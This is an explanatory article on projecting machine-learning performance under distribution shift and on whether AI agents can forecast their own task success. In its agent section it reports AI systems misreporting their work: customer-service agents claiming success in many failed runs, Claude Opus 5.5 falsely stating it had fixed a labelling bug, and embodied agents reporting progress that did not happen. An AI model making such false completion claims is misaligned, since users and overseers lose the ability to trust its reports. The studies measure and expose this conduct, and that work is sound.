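Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. If the agreement line has a = 0.9 and b = −0.5, a model that was right 90% of the time on old data has a projected accuracy of about 74% on the new data.

The models have to differ enough for this to work. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) studied groups of models trained from the same large pretrained model. When each copy began its final training with a different random last layer, the projected scores on reading questions about Reddit posts were off by an average of 3.5% of the true score. When the copies differed only in the order of their training data, the average error was 9.6%. On artificially degraded photographs, the error was 14.6% with different last layers and 37.0% with different data orders.

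Developers can also sometimes tell when the method will fail. On tissue images from different hospitals, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line, so developers could have seen from the scattered agreement points not to use the projection. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) tries to avoid shared mistakes by adding a different, general-purpose model. It blends the two models' answers into a substitute answer key and measures how closely the original model agrees with that key.

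### The same patients, three projections

All these methods depend on an assumption about what changed, and the new inputs alone can't confirm it. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients in a hospital's old records had sepsis. The software raised an alert for 80 of them and for 90 of the other 900, so 80 of its 170 alerts, or 47%, were right. Next month, 240 of every 1,000 patients trigger an alert. The hospital has their readings but not their diagnoses, and at least three explanations fit what it sees:

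| What changed | Patients with sepsis, per 1,000 | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| The triggering readings are more common but carry the same risk of sepsis (covariate shift) | 131 | 113 of 240 (47%) |
| Sepsis is more common but looks the same (label shift) | 200 | 160 of 240 (67%) |
| A virus gives patients without sepsis the triggering readings (concept drift) | 100 | 80 of 240 (33%) |

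The readings are the same under all three explanations, so no calculation from them can show which is correct. A method that correctly projects 47% under covariate shift must therefore be wrong if the cause was label shift.

Garg and colleagues proved the general result that nobody can determine an arbitrary model's new accuracy unless some assumption about the change fixes P_new(y | x), the new relation between inputs and right answers. This holds even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs. Anyone who knew that relation could also work out the best possible predictor for the new conditions, so projecting a model's accuracy is in this sense as hard as solving the original task again.

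The result does not rule out good projections when people know something about the cause of a change. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, showed how much the cause matters, using a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music streaming service. In one scenario, customers actually used the service less. In another, a fault in combining two data tables set recorded activity to zero for a random half of customers. A third combined both. The next table shows the average error in the projected F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

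| | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost exact when behaviour had changed. After the data fault, it did worse than assuming nothing had changed, because it treated active customers with a recorded activity of zero as inactive customers, who are more likely to cancel. *Optimal transport* matches each new record to an old one and keeps the old outcome, so it assumes that only the recorded data changed. It worked for the data fault but failed badly when behaviour had changed.

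Leest and colleagues therefore propose examining the data system itself. If its logs show that a data table failed to load, engineers can reproduce the fault in old records with known outcomes and measure how much performance drops. In their experiments, treating data faults and changes in the population separately generally improved the projections. Similarly, tests for the virus would show which row of the table in the sepsis example applies.

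### How large are the errors in recent tests?

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) compared several methods on image and text data. Thresholded confidence was off by 6.6 points on average. Its projections were too high in 71% of the tests, and in those tests they were too high by an average of 8.2 points. A hospital deciding whether to keep using a model would probably prefer projections that are too low.

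Mishra and Liu built on an earlier method that looks for a worst case. It trains a second model, called a critic, to agree with the original on old data and to disagree with it as much as possible on new data. If the critic can match the original's old answers and still contradict many of its new ones, the old data leave room for many errors in the new conditions. The method then gives a lower limit:

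new accuracy ≥ old accuracy − (disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data) − allowance for sampling error

Their version discounts disagreement on new cases that resemble old ones, since there is little reason to expect more errors on those cases. The next table covers models trained without a technique designed to hide the differences between old and new data. In this table, both worst-case methods use the models' logits and include the allowance for sampling error.

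| | Average distance from actual accuracy | Share of projections that were not too high |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | 6.6 points | 29% |
| Earlier worst-case method | 15.3 points | 99% |
| Version by Mishra and Liu | 11.9 points | 93% |

The worst-case methods give lower limits, which should fall below the true value, so part of the distance is intentional. But a limit 12 points too low could lead a hospital to switch off a model that still works. When models were trained to hide the differences between old and new data, the share of valid limits fell to 75% for the earlier method and 73% for the new one. For the models in the table, leaving out the allowance for sampling error cut the average distance to 10.0 points for the earlier method and 9.4 for the new one, but then only 68% and 49% of the limits were valid.

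Even a worst-case limit relies on an assumption about the change. The full formula includes another term, λ, that is large when no single model can do well in both the old and the new conditions. Mishra and Liu set λ to zero, which assumes that the same rule gives the right answers in both. If a virus changed what a fever indicates, the limit could be too high. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that λ can't generally be estimated without labels from the new conditions.

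The most recent of these tests also shows that overall accuracy is the easiest measure to project. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts confidence separately for each class, so that a common class does not hide errors in a rare one, and averages several methods. It tests the result on degraded photographs and on images of skin lesions from seven other collections, 197 shifts in total. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

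| Measure projected | Best existing method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUROC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| F1 | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| Sensitivity (share of true cases found) | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision (share of positive calls that are right) | 27.3 | 24.1 |

The team chose a different combination of methods for each task and measure, which may make the new method look better than it would in ordinary use. Even so, its error for precision was 24 points. A nurse needs to know the precision of sepsis alerts, which is the share of them that are correct. Accuracy would be of little use to the nurse, since software that never raised an alert would be 95% accurate on a ward where 5% of patients have sepsis. The errors were large partly because the test averaged precision over many classes, some very rare, but sepsis is also uncommon on most wards.

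Li and colleagues designed their method for changes of scanner, imaging procedure or site. They advise users to make sure the new patients come from a similar population with similar disease patterns, a condition that would exclude the first months of a pandemic. For more severe shifts, they recommend checking a small labelled sample.

Such a sample can be small. If a system is right 80% of the time, checking 100 randomly chosen new cases gives an estimate that is off by about 3 points on average. The best label-free method for estimating accuracy has about the same error, but checking cases requires no assumption about how the conditions changed. Label-free projections are therefore most useful when outcomes take months to arrive or finding them requires scarce experts.

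### Prediction sets that adjust

A system can also express uncertainty through the size of its *prediction set*, a range or list of possible answers built to contain the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The usual way to build one is *conformal prediction*, which uses a model's errors on past cases outside its training data.

Suppose a route planner predicts a trip of 40 minutes. Its developers sort its errors on 99 past trips and find that the 90th smallest was 12 minutes, so the planner shows a range of 28 to 52 minutes. If the new trip is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 90% chance that the actual time falls within the range. The calculation works for any model, good or bad, but it requires the old and new trips to be interchangeable, which they aren't if the new trip takes place in the first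 snowstorm of the year.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, made the ranges respond to misses. Let α be the target miss rate, here 10%, and α_t the rate the system uses to build the range for case t. Let err_t be 1 if the right answer fell outside that range and 0 if it fell inside. The next value is then

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

The step size γ controls how fast the ranges react. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005, so a miss lowers α_t by 0.45 percentage points and widens the next range. A hit raises α_t by 0.05 points and narrows the next range. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the ranges settle where about one case in ten is a miss.

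The method comes with a guarantee that holds for any kind of change, including concept drift. If α_t starts at 10%, the share of misses over T cases differs from 10% by at most

(0.9 + γ) / (γT)

With γ at 0.005, this bound is 181/T. The guarantee therefore allows a miss rate from 0% to 28% after 1,000 cases, and from 8.2% to 11.8% after 10,000. A daily stock market forecast takes about 40 years to reach 10,000 cases.

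The method did much better than that in practice. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks, and showed the results for four on which fixed ranges had clearly failed. Over two-year windows, the adaptive ranges contained the actual volatility about 90% of the time, with no more variation than chance would produce. This held for the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when the fixed ranges contained the actual volatility far less often.

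The guarantee covers only the long-run average, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual guarantee. Misses can cluster in the first days of a crisis as long as there are fewer later. If α_t falls below zero, the range includes every possible value, which counts as a hit but is useless. A driver who sees a range of 28 to 52 minutes therefore can't conclude that this trip has a 90% chance of falling within it.

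The method also can adjust only after an answer has been checked against the outcome. The planner's prediction can be checked when the trip ends, and a stock's volatility is known the next day, but a bank may wait months to see whether a borrower defaults. Until outcomes arrive, the ranges stay as they are. Wider ranges show that recent predictions were poor, but they can't be used to predict a change that has not yet caused errors.

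### Alarms for harmful shift

Sometimes users only need to know whether a model has become unreliable. An alarm that compares new inputs with old ones is easy to build, but many of the shifts it detects are harmless. According to Leest and colleagues, measures of input change correlate only weakly with lost performance. Performance may hardly change when a fault empties a whole group of data columns, yet drop sharply after a short delay in updating one important column.

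Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built an alarm for shifts the model may be unable to handle. Like the worst-case method above, it trains other models to match the original's performance on old data and disagree with it on new cases. The training gives more weight to agreement on a single old case than to disagreement on all the new cases together. The researchers then repeat the training with fresh cases from the old conditions in place of the new ones. The alarm goes off if the other models disagree with the original much more often on the new cases than on these fresh old ones.

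This alarm could work with as few as ten new cases, whereas an earlier test needed about 200 to detect changes in images with confidence. Speed matters on a ward because bad alerts affect patients every week they continue. But the alarm doesn't estimate how much accuracy the model has lost.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether accuracy has dropped by more than a margin that the user sets. A small model is trained to predict whether each answer is right, using 12 signals such as the highest probability and the gap between the top two. A statistical test then compares the average prediction on new cases with the average on old ones. The test assumes that accuracy has fallen too far, and returns "suitable" only when the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", which can happen simply because there were too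 few cases.

The researchers ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images from various regions and years, with the margin set to zero. The filter never returned "suitable" in the about 8,400 experiments where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, but it occasionally returned "suitable" after smaller drops. When accuracy had risen by up to 3 points, the filter was often inconclusive.

These results apply to covariate shift and to average accuracy, so the filter could pass a model that has become dangerous for a small group of patients. The filter's guarantee against wrongly returning "suitable" also depends on how well the small model's predictions match reality in the new conditions, which nobody can check without labels. Pouget and colleagues suggest that developers regularly label a small sample of new data and adjust the margin by the error they find.

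None of these alarms can detect pure concept drift. If bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, patients with the same readings as before may stop responding to it, and a model that recommends the drug will be wrong more often without any visible change in its input data.

### When there is only a description

A company that plans to start night deliveries can't apply any of these alarms to images it has not yet taken. It can, however, make conditional statements from past results. For the vision system above:

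- If 10% of driving is at night, expect 92.5% accuracy.
- If 40% is at night, expect 85%.
- If 70% is at night, expect 77.5%.

Such statements describe how well the system will do if a condition occurs, without predicting whether it will. The developers therefore don't need to predict the company's schedule, and the company can look up the line that matches its plans. The statements rely on the same assumptions as reweighting, so each should also list the conditions the test covered.

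Projections are only as good as the breakdown of past results they are based on. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) describes an audit of commercial systems that classified faces by gender. The highest error rate among these systems was under 1% for light-skinned men and 35% for dark-skinned women. Common test sets showed mostly light-skinned people, so a single accuracy figure hid the difference. Groh recommends asking experts to list the circumstances that could matter, such as who is in the data and when, where and why it was collected. Developers can then collect test cases for each.

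The number of possible situations grows quickly when conditions combine. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain or a dirty lens, produce 1,024 combinations. A system that works in rain and in darkness may still fail on a rainy night, so developers can't safely predict its performance there by adding up the separate effects.

*Stress tests* fill some of the gaps with simulated or altered data, such as the artificial snow and dusk that Planer and Sierchio used for their simulated car. In *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, Bayram and Ahmed (2023) show how much the results depend on the task. They trained common types of model on 20,000 artificial data points, then moved or stretched the input distribution without changing the rule for the right answer. With two input variables, random forests were the most robust type, losing between 0.1% and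 2.1% of their performance. With four, most models lost more than 25%, and the complexity of the rule mattered more than the type of model. Someone who saw only the two-variable tests would have been far too optimistic about random forests.

A stress test can estimate how much accuracy a system will lose if, for example, its images get darker by a given amount. The estimate is most convincing when engineers know exactly how the change works, as when a table fails to load. Simulated snow may leave out whatever confuses the system in real snow, such as glare or covered road markings, and the result would then apply only to the simulation.

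Developers can also use *backtesting*, which treats a past period as if it were the future. For example, they train a model on data up to 2018, test it on 2019 and 2020, and repeat this with other cutoff years to see how fast performance usually declines. The sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 went through one such test, and its extra errors on patients from about a decade later can be used to project the effect of slow change.

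Backtests matter because performance often falls even when nobody can identify what changed. Groh describes how researchers rebuilt two popular image tests by closely following the original procedures. The researchers found no obvious difference between the old and new photographs, yet accuracy fell by 3% to 15% across 67 models on one test and 34 on the other. A projection that assumes no loss on new data is therefore probably too high.

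Backtesting can test a system only against changes that have already happened. If ten years of data contain no sudden break, and breaks occur independently from year to year, the chance of a break could still be as high as 26% per year at 95% confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. For example, a hospital could have carefully backtested its sepsis alerts on records from 2010 to 2019 and found nothing like the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in spring 2020.

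### When nobody saw the change coming

Nobody can state in advance how accurate a system will be after an unforeseen change, but developers can report the conditions in which they tested it. A description such as "Tested on adults in ordinary winters" gives a nurse a reason to doubt the system's recommendations when the wards fill with an unfamiliar illness, even though it doesn't estimate the system's accuracy in that situation.

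Once the change begins, the hospital can apply the alarms and projections described above to the new inputs. They will be least reliable at this point, because they depend on assumptions about the change that are still guesses. Diagnoses are better evidence. If doctors checked 100 randomly chosen alerts, the share that were right would have a standard error of about 5 points, which is usually small enough to distinguish the 33% in the virus example from the earlier 47%.

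Groh argues for making such checks permanent through *dynamic benchmarks*, which repeatedly test a system on newly collected data. The developers specify in advance where the data come from, who decides the right answers and how large each batch must be. This shortens the time during which a system's published accuracy is out of date, but each test still measures performance only under conditions that have already occurred.

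### What providers have to declare

EU law requires some of this information. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to declare accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the accuracy users can expect and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. This is close to a conditional statement, but neither article explicitly requires a numerical projection for changed conditions. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance in January 2025 recommending that makers of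 AI-enabled devices describe known limitations and performance, including performance in relevant patient subgroups. The draft also discusses plans for monitoring performance after release. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and the agency's separate December 2024 guidance on "predetermined change control plans" covers changes that makers plan for their software, not changes in the patients it is used on.

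## Can AI agents predict whether they will finish a task?

A coding agent may read a bug report, search a dozen files, edit several of them, run tests and revise its edits before it submits a patch. A developer deciding whether to delegate the bug wants to know how likely the patch is to work, preferably before the agent starts. The agent would still be stating its confidence, but in the result of many steps rather than in a single answer.

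Success at individual steps is a poor guide to success at the whole task. If a task has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, and one mistake ruins the result, the task succeeds only 36% of the time. Real agents can repair some mistakes, but early mistakes can also spoil later steps. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents keep building on their own code, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps but solved only 18.5% of the tasks. Success also depends partly on luck. Gemini 4 Argon solved 10.1% of the tasks in an average attempt but 27.5% at least once in four attempts, so even an ideal forecaster could not always predict which attempt would succeed.

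Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the quantity to forecast as

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | I)

"IS" stands for "I succeed", and "I" on its own stands for the information available at the time of the forecast. At the start, this is the task description and the existing code. Later it also includes the work so far, and at the end it includes the finished patch. The correct forecast can therefore change during a task. For example, it may be 60% at the start and 20% an hour later, after the agent discovers that a library it needs is missing.

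### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues had agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read the code and its history but not run anything. The study tests how well a model judges the work of another copy of itself.

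The second agent gave one estimate before the work and one after seeing the finished patch. In another version, it was instructed to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast, before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast, after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast, after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
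| AUROC, before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average forecast was at least 20 points too high. If each model had given its overall success rate as its forecast for every task, its Brier score would have been 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores they achieved by any method were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

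For all three models, forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards. With only 100 tasks, this difference could be chance. The 95% interval for GPT runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Still, a finished patch provides much more information, and there is no sign that it helped. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. On one task involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the early forecast was 45% because the agent would have to guess the exact name of a setting. The reviewer gave 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

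Having the reviewer look for bugs can counter this overconfidence. An ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix for a library catalogue an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would still drop the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance. That patch failed too. Looking for bugs raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

For GPT, however, the bug hunt lowered forecasts by about the same amount on tasks the agent had solved (11 points) as on those it had not (12 points). For Gemini and Claude, it lowered forecasts more on failures than on successes (18 points against 5, and 16 against 8), as a useful review should, although these differences could also be due to chance. *Platt scaling*, which takes less computation, fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated figures into actual success rates. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews,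 it gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. So low a score on only 100 tasks suggests that the team fitted the curve to the same tasks. GPT's reviews also barely separated good patches from bad ones, so the corrected figures must mostly have been close to 35% and would be little help in choosing a patch.

A second opinion from another company's model would not have helped much. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

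The team also asked the agents for forecasts a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% to 37% to 17%. Its forecasts fell on 97% of tasks, and by about as much on tasks it completed as on tasks it failed. Halfway through, Claude's ECE was only 0.19, its best in the study, because its average forecast happened to be close to the true success rate at that point. Its AUROC was 0.52, which is close to chance.

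### What an inflated forecast costs

Suppose a working patch is worth 10 to the developer and a failed one costs 5 in wasted review. If the chance of success is p, delegating the task is worth

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

Gemini forecasts a 77% success rate, which would make delegating to it worth 6.55 per task. It actually succeeds 22% of the time, so delegating to it loses 1.70 per task. Delegation breaks even at a success rate of one in three, so only GPT's agent, of the three, is worth using on every task, with a gain of just 0.25 per task.

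In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked GPT, Claude and Llama models to predict their success at 1,140 short Python tasks, and every model overestimated how well it would do. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts, each of which paid $1 if the model solved a task and cost it $1 if it failed. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, and one that accepted only the tasks it would solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

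The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Some models improved after seeing their failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, and its profits rose. It had mainly become more cautious about acting on its forecasts, which had fallen much less than its acceptance rate. It had not become better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts almost as often as before and earned roughly nothing.

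Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in both experiments because a reasoning model could solve such short tasks before giving its forecast. The results may not apply to the same models with reasoning switched on.

### Harder tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) avoided that problem by using longer jobs that agents do by typing commands into a computer, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. It compared GLM-5.2, a large open model, with two 9-billion-parameter models on one test of 100 tasks and a harder one of 89. Each model forecast its success from the task description alone and made 32 attempts at each task.

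| | Easier test: solved | Easier test: forecast | Harder test: solved | Harder test: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

The gaps were 13, 22 and 38 points on the easier test and 15, 24 and 41 on the harder one. Overconfidence grew with difficulty, consistent with the hard-easy effect, but only slightly, because the forecasts fell almost as far as the results did. If a user had subtracted each model's gap on the easier test from its forecasts on the harder one, the corrected forecasts would have been only two or three points too high on average.

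That correction works for averages, and each model needs a different one. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. On the easier test, the Brier scores were 0.21 for GLM and 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. Each model would again have scored at least as well by always stating its own success rate.

Evidence on models released since September 2026 is thinner, and much of it is indirect. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol to predict how long they would take on each of 222 tasks, then timed them. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9 for Astra, 2.6 for Fable and 3.8 for Sol. Most were too long, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. The forecasts did rise roughly in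 proportion to the actual times. Sol's were about three times too long for both short and long tasks, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error. The study did not ask the agents to predict whether they would succeed, and an agent that overestimates its running time may still overestimate its chance of success.

### Forecasts while the work is under way

If forecasts became more accurate during a task, a developer could stop an attempt early when it was likely to fail. In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new forecast after every action on 499 software tasks. Only four of the ten separated successes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first action. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, whereas Kaddour and colleagues saw the opposite trend in Claude Opus 4.5. The two studies used different models,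 tasks and methods. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues showed the record to a separate reviewer and told it to consider signs of confusion. Changes in confidence may therefore depend more on whether the agent or a reviewer makes the forecast, and on the instructions it receives, than on how the work is going.

In long web searches, models' stated confidence predicted success much better when they gave their final answer than while they were still searching. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer 646 difficult questions eight times each and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities had an average AUROC above 0.60. At 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Stated confidence reached 0.85 with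 the final answer.

The researchers attribute the late jump to changes of direction. On the main English-language test, agents openly abandoned their line of search in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. One agent was looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 95% after it combined the clues differently and found the right man. Its earlier estimates were for lines of search it had since given up. Li, Yu and colleagues found that letting a run finish and restarting it if the final confidence was low worked better than interrupting it midway.

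An AUROC of 0.85 is far better than the 0.51 to 0.58 for reviews of finished patches. This may be because a web search often ends with a page that either confirms the answer or doesn't, while a wrong patch can look as coherent as a right one.

Household robots need to notice when an action fails. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in simulated homes, where some actions silently failed and some finished steps were later undone. The models' forecasts of the final result became more accurate as the work went on, but the models increasingly overestimated how much they had already done. They often reported progress when nothing had changed and failed to notice when an earlier step had been undone. Both errors distorted later forecasts.

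When an agent says it has finished a task, it is in effect predicting success without giving a probability. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs by customer-service agents. Where only the agent could change the records, it claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed runs. In a telecoms setting where the customer also had to act, it did so in 3% of failed runs. Language models that reviewed the transcripts were poor at detecting these false claims, with an AUROC of at most 0.65. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83, but it requires training on runs with known outcomes.

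The newest agents make such claims too. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46.1% of its attempts on *sudo L7* (2026), a test of difficult engineering work. In one failed attempt, its report opened with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" although known labelling problems remained. On the same task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 repaired less, but it described the one bug it had fixed and listed what it could not fix without the original data.

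### Training agents on how the task ends

The calibration rewards used for single answers can be extended to whole tasks. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had an agent state a confidence c_t at every step t. The target is

c_t ≈ P(Y = 1 | h_t)

Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and h_t is everything the agent has seen so far. The agent tries each training task six times. When an attempt ends, each of its steps receives a reward of 1 − (c_t − Y)², plus smaller terms for correct formatting and for spreading out the confidence figures. Hathidara scored the final result rather than each action because several actions may be reasonable at a given step.

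The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, working on household tasks in a text-based simulation. It succeeded about 20% of the time both before and after training. Training with each of four versions of the reward cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Most of that improvement probably came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of all steps that belonged to successful attempts. That share is lower than the success rate because failed attempts last longer.

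The ranking improved less. AUROC on the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of those steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Hathidara then separated two abilities that an overall AUROC combines: recognising which tasks the agent can do, and recognising which attempts at the same task are going well. Training made the agent better at recognising which tasks it could do, from the first step. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, the early AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable change. In a second simulated world, the agent got better at judging attempts, but only in the opening steps. A developer could use forecasts like these to decide which tasks to delegate, but they would be a weak basis for choosing among several finished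 attempts.

When Hathidara pooled all the steps, counting steps separated successes from failures better than the trained agent's confidence did, because failed attempts last longer. A high AUROC for forecasts made during a task and pooled this way may therefore mean only that long runs tend to fail.

### Asking about effort, ability or skill

Asking models how much effort a question took, or how able they were to answer it, may predict errors better than asking how confident they are. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 sets and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on six scales besides confidence, including effort and ability. For most models, one of these two predicted errors better than confidence. The best scale for each model beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 points of AUROC, though choosing the best of several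 scales after seeing the results exaggerates the advantage. Effort was the most useful scale for questions that needed reasoning, but confidence and ability did better for recalling facts.

The ratings also helped some models decide when to decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 32% of the hard questions it chose to answer. That rose to 35% when it first considered its confidence, and to 39% when it considered the effort required. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 53% in every condition because it rarely declined.

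These results come from single answers, so they may not carry over to agents. They are still a good reason to try effort ratings on long tasks, which mostly require reasoning. But a user would need past outcomes to convert an effort rating of 7 into a probability.

Asking a model how good it is at a whole type of task is closer to asking for a performance projection. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) gave four models descriptions of 31 prediction problems, such as whether a flight would be late or a patient would return to hospital, and asked how well they would do. GPT-4o's ratings were somewhat related to its results, while the smaller models' ratings were almost unrelated to theirs.

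The spread of a model's predictions on cases without known answers was a better signal of its performance. If a model gives every patient nearly the same risk, it has probably found nothing that distinguishes them. This spread explained about 60% of the variation in performance across problems for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama-3.1-8B. It is also easy to measure because it requires no diagnoses or arrival times.

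### Using the ranking without the level

None of these agents' success forecasts can be taken at face value as probabilities, but they are sometimes useful for ranking tasks, as a test on unsolved mathematics shows. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They removed the conjectures that someone had already solved or that had faulty wording, and the model then tried to solve the remaining 87.

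| Stated chance | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved 10.3% of the conjectures. Part of that gap comes from selection, because a model that picks the problems it rates most highly will tend to pick those it has overrated. Its forecasts for randomly chosen conjectures might have been less inflated. The AUROC was 0.71, but with nine successes its standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could be anywhere from barely above chance to very good.

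Whether such a ranking is worth using depends on how bad a failure is. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or more (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). If a solution earns 10 points and a failure loses 5, even the top group loses about 1.5 points per attempt. If a failure loses only 1 point, because it wastes some computing time and nobody has to check the result, the top group gains about 1.6 points per attempt and the rest lose 0.2. A mathematician could then use the ranking to choose which conjectures to attempt, even though the stated probabilities are wrong by a factor of about six.

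To find an agent's actual success rate, a user has to count outcomes. A small sample is enough, as with the sepsis alerts. A user with a log of 50 finished tasks could easily see that an agent with a forecast of 77% succeeds only about 22% of the time. The log has to cover the same model and the same kind of work, and that kind may have to be defined narrowly. When Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini predict different columns of the same table, its performance varied widely. Only 19% of the variation was between tables, and the rest was between questions about the same data.

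## How can one test whether a confidence report helps people decide?

A confidence report helps people only if they make better decisions with it than without it. Suppose a nurse and an AI system judge the same 100 cases. The AI reports high confidence in 50 cases and is right in 90% of them. It reports low confidence in the other 50 and is right in half of them. The nurse, working alone, is right in 65% of each group.

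Without the report, the nurse does best by always following the AI, which gives 45 + 25 = 70 right decisions per 100 cases. With the report, the nurse can follow the AI when its confidence is high and decide alone otherwise, which gives 45 + 32.5 = 77.5, a gain of 7.5. If a real nurse with the report gets 72 right, the nurse has achieved 2 of the possible 7.5 extra right decisions.

Now suppose conditions change, and the AI's high-confidence answers are right only 60% of the time.

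| | Right decisions, ordinary conditions | Right decisions, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse decides alone | 65 | 65 |
| Nurse always follows the AI | 70 | 55 |
| Nurse follows the AI only when its confidence is high | 77.5 | 62.5 |

The rule that was best is now worse than ignoring the AI, so a nurse who knew about the drop in the AI's performance would decide alone. An accurate performance projection would therefore help a nurse who would otherwise have kept the old rule make 2.5 more correct decisions per 100.

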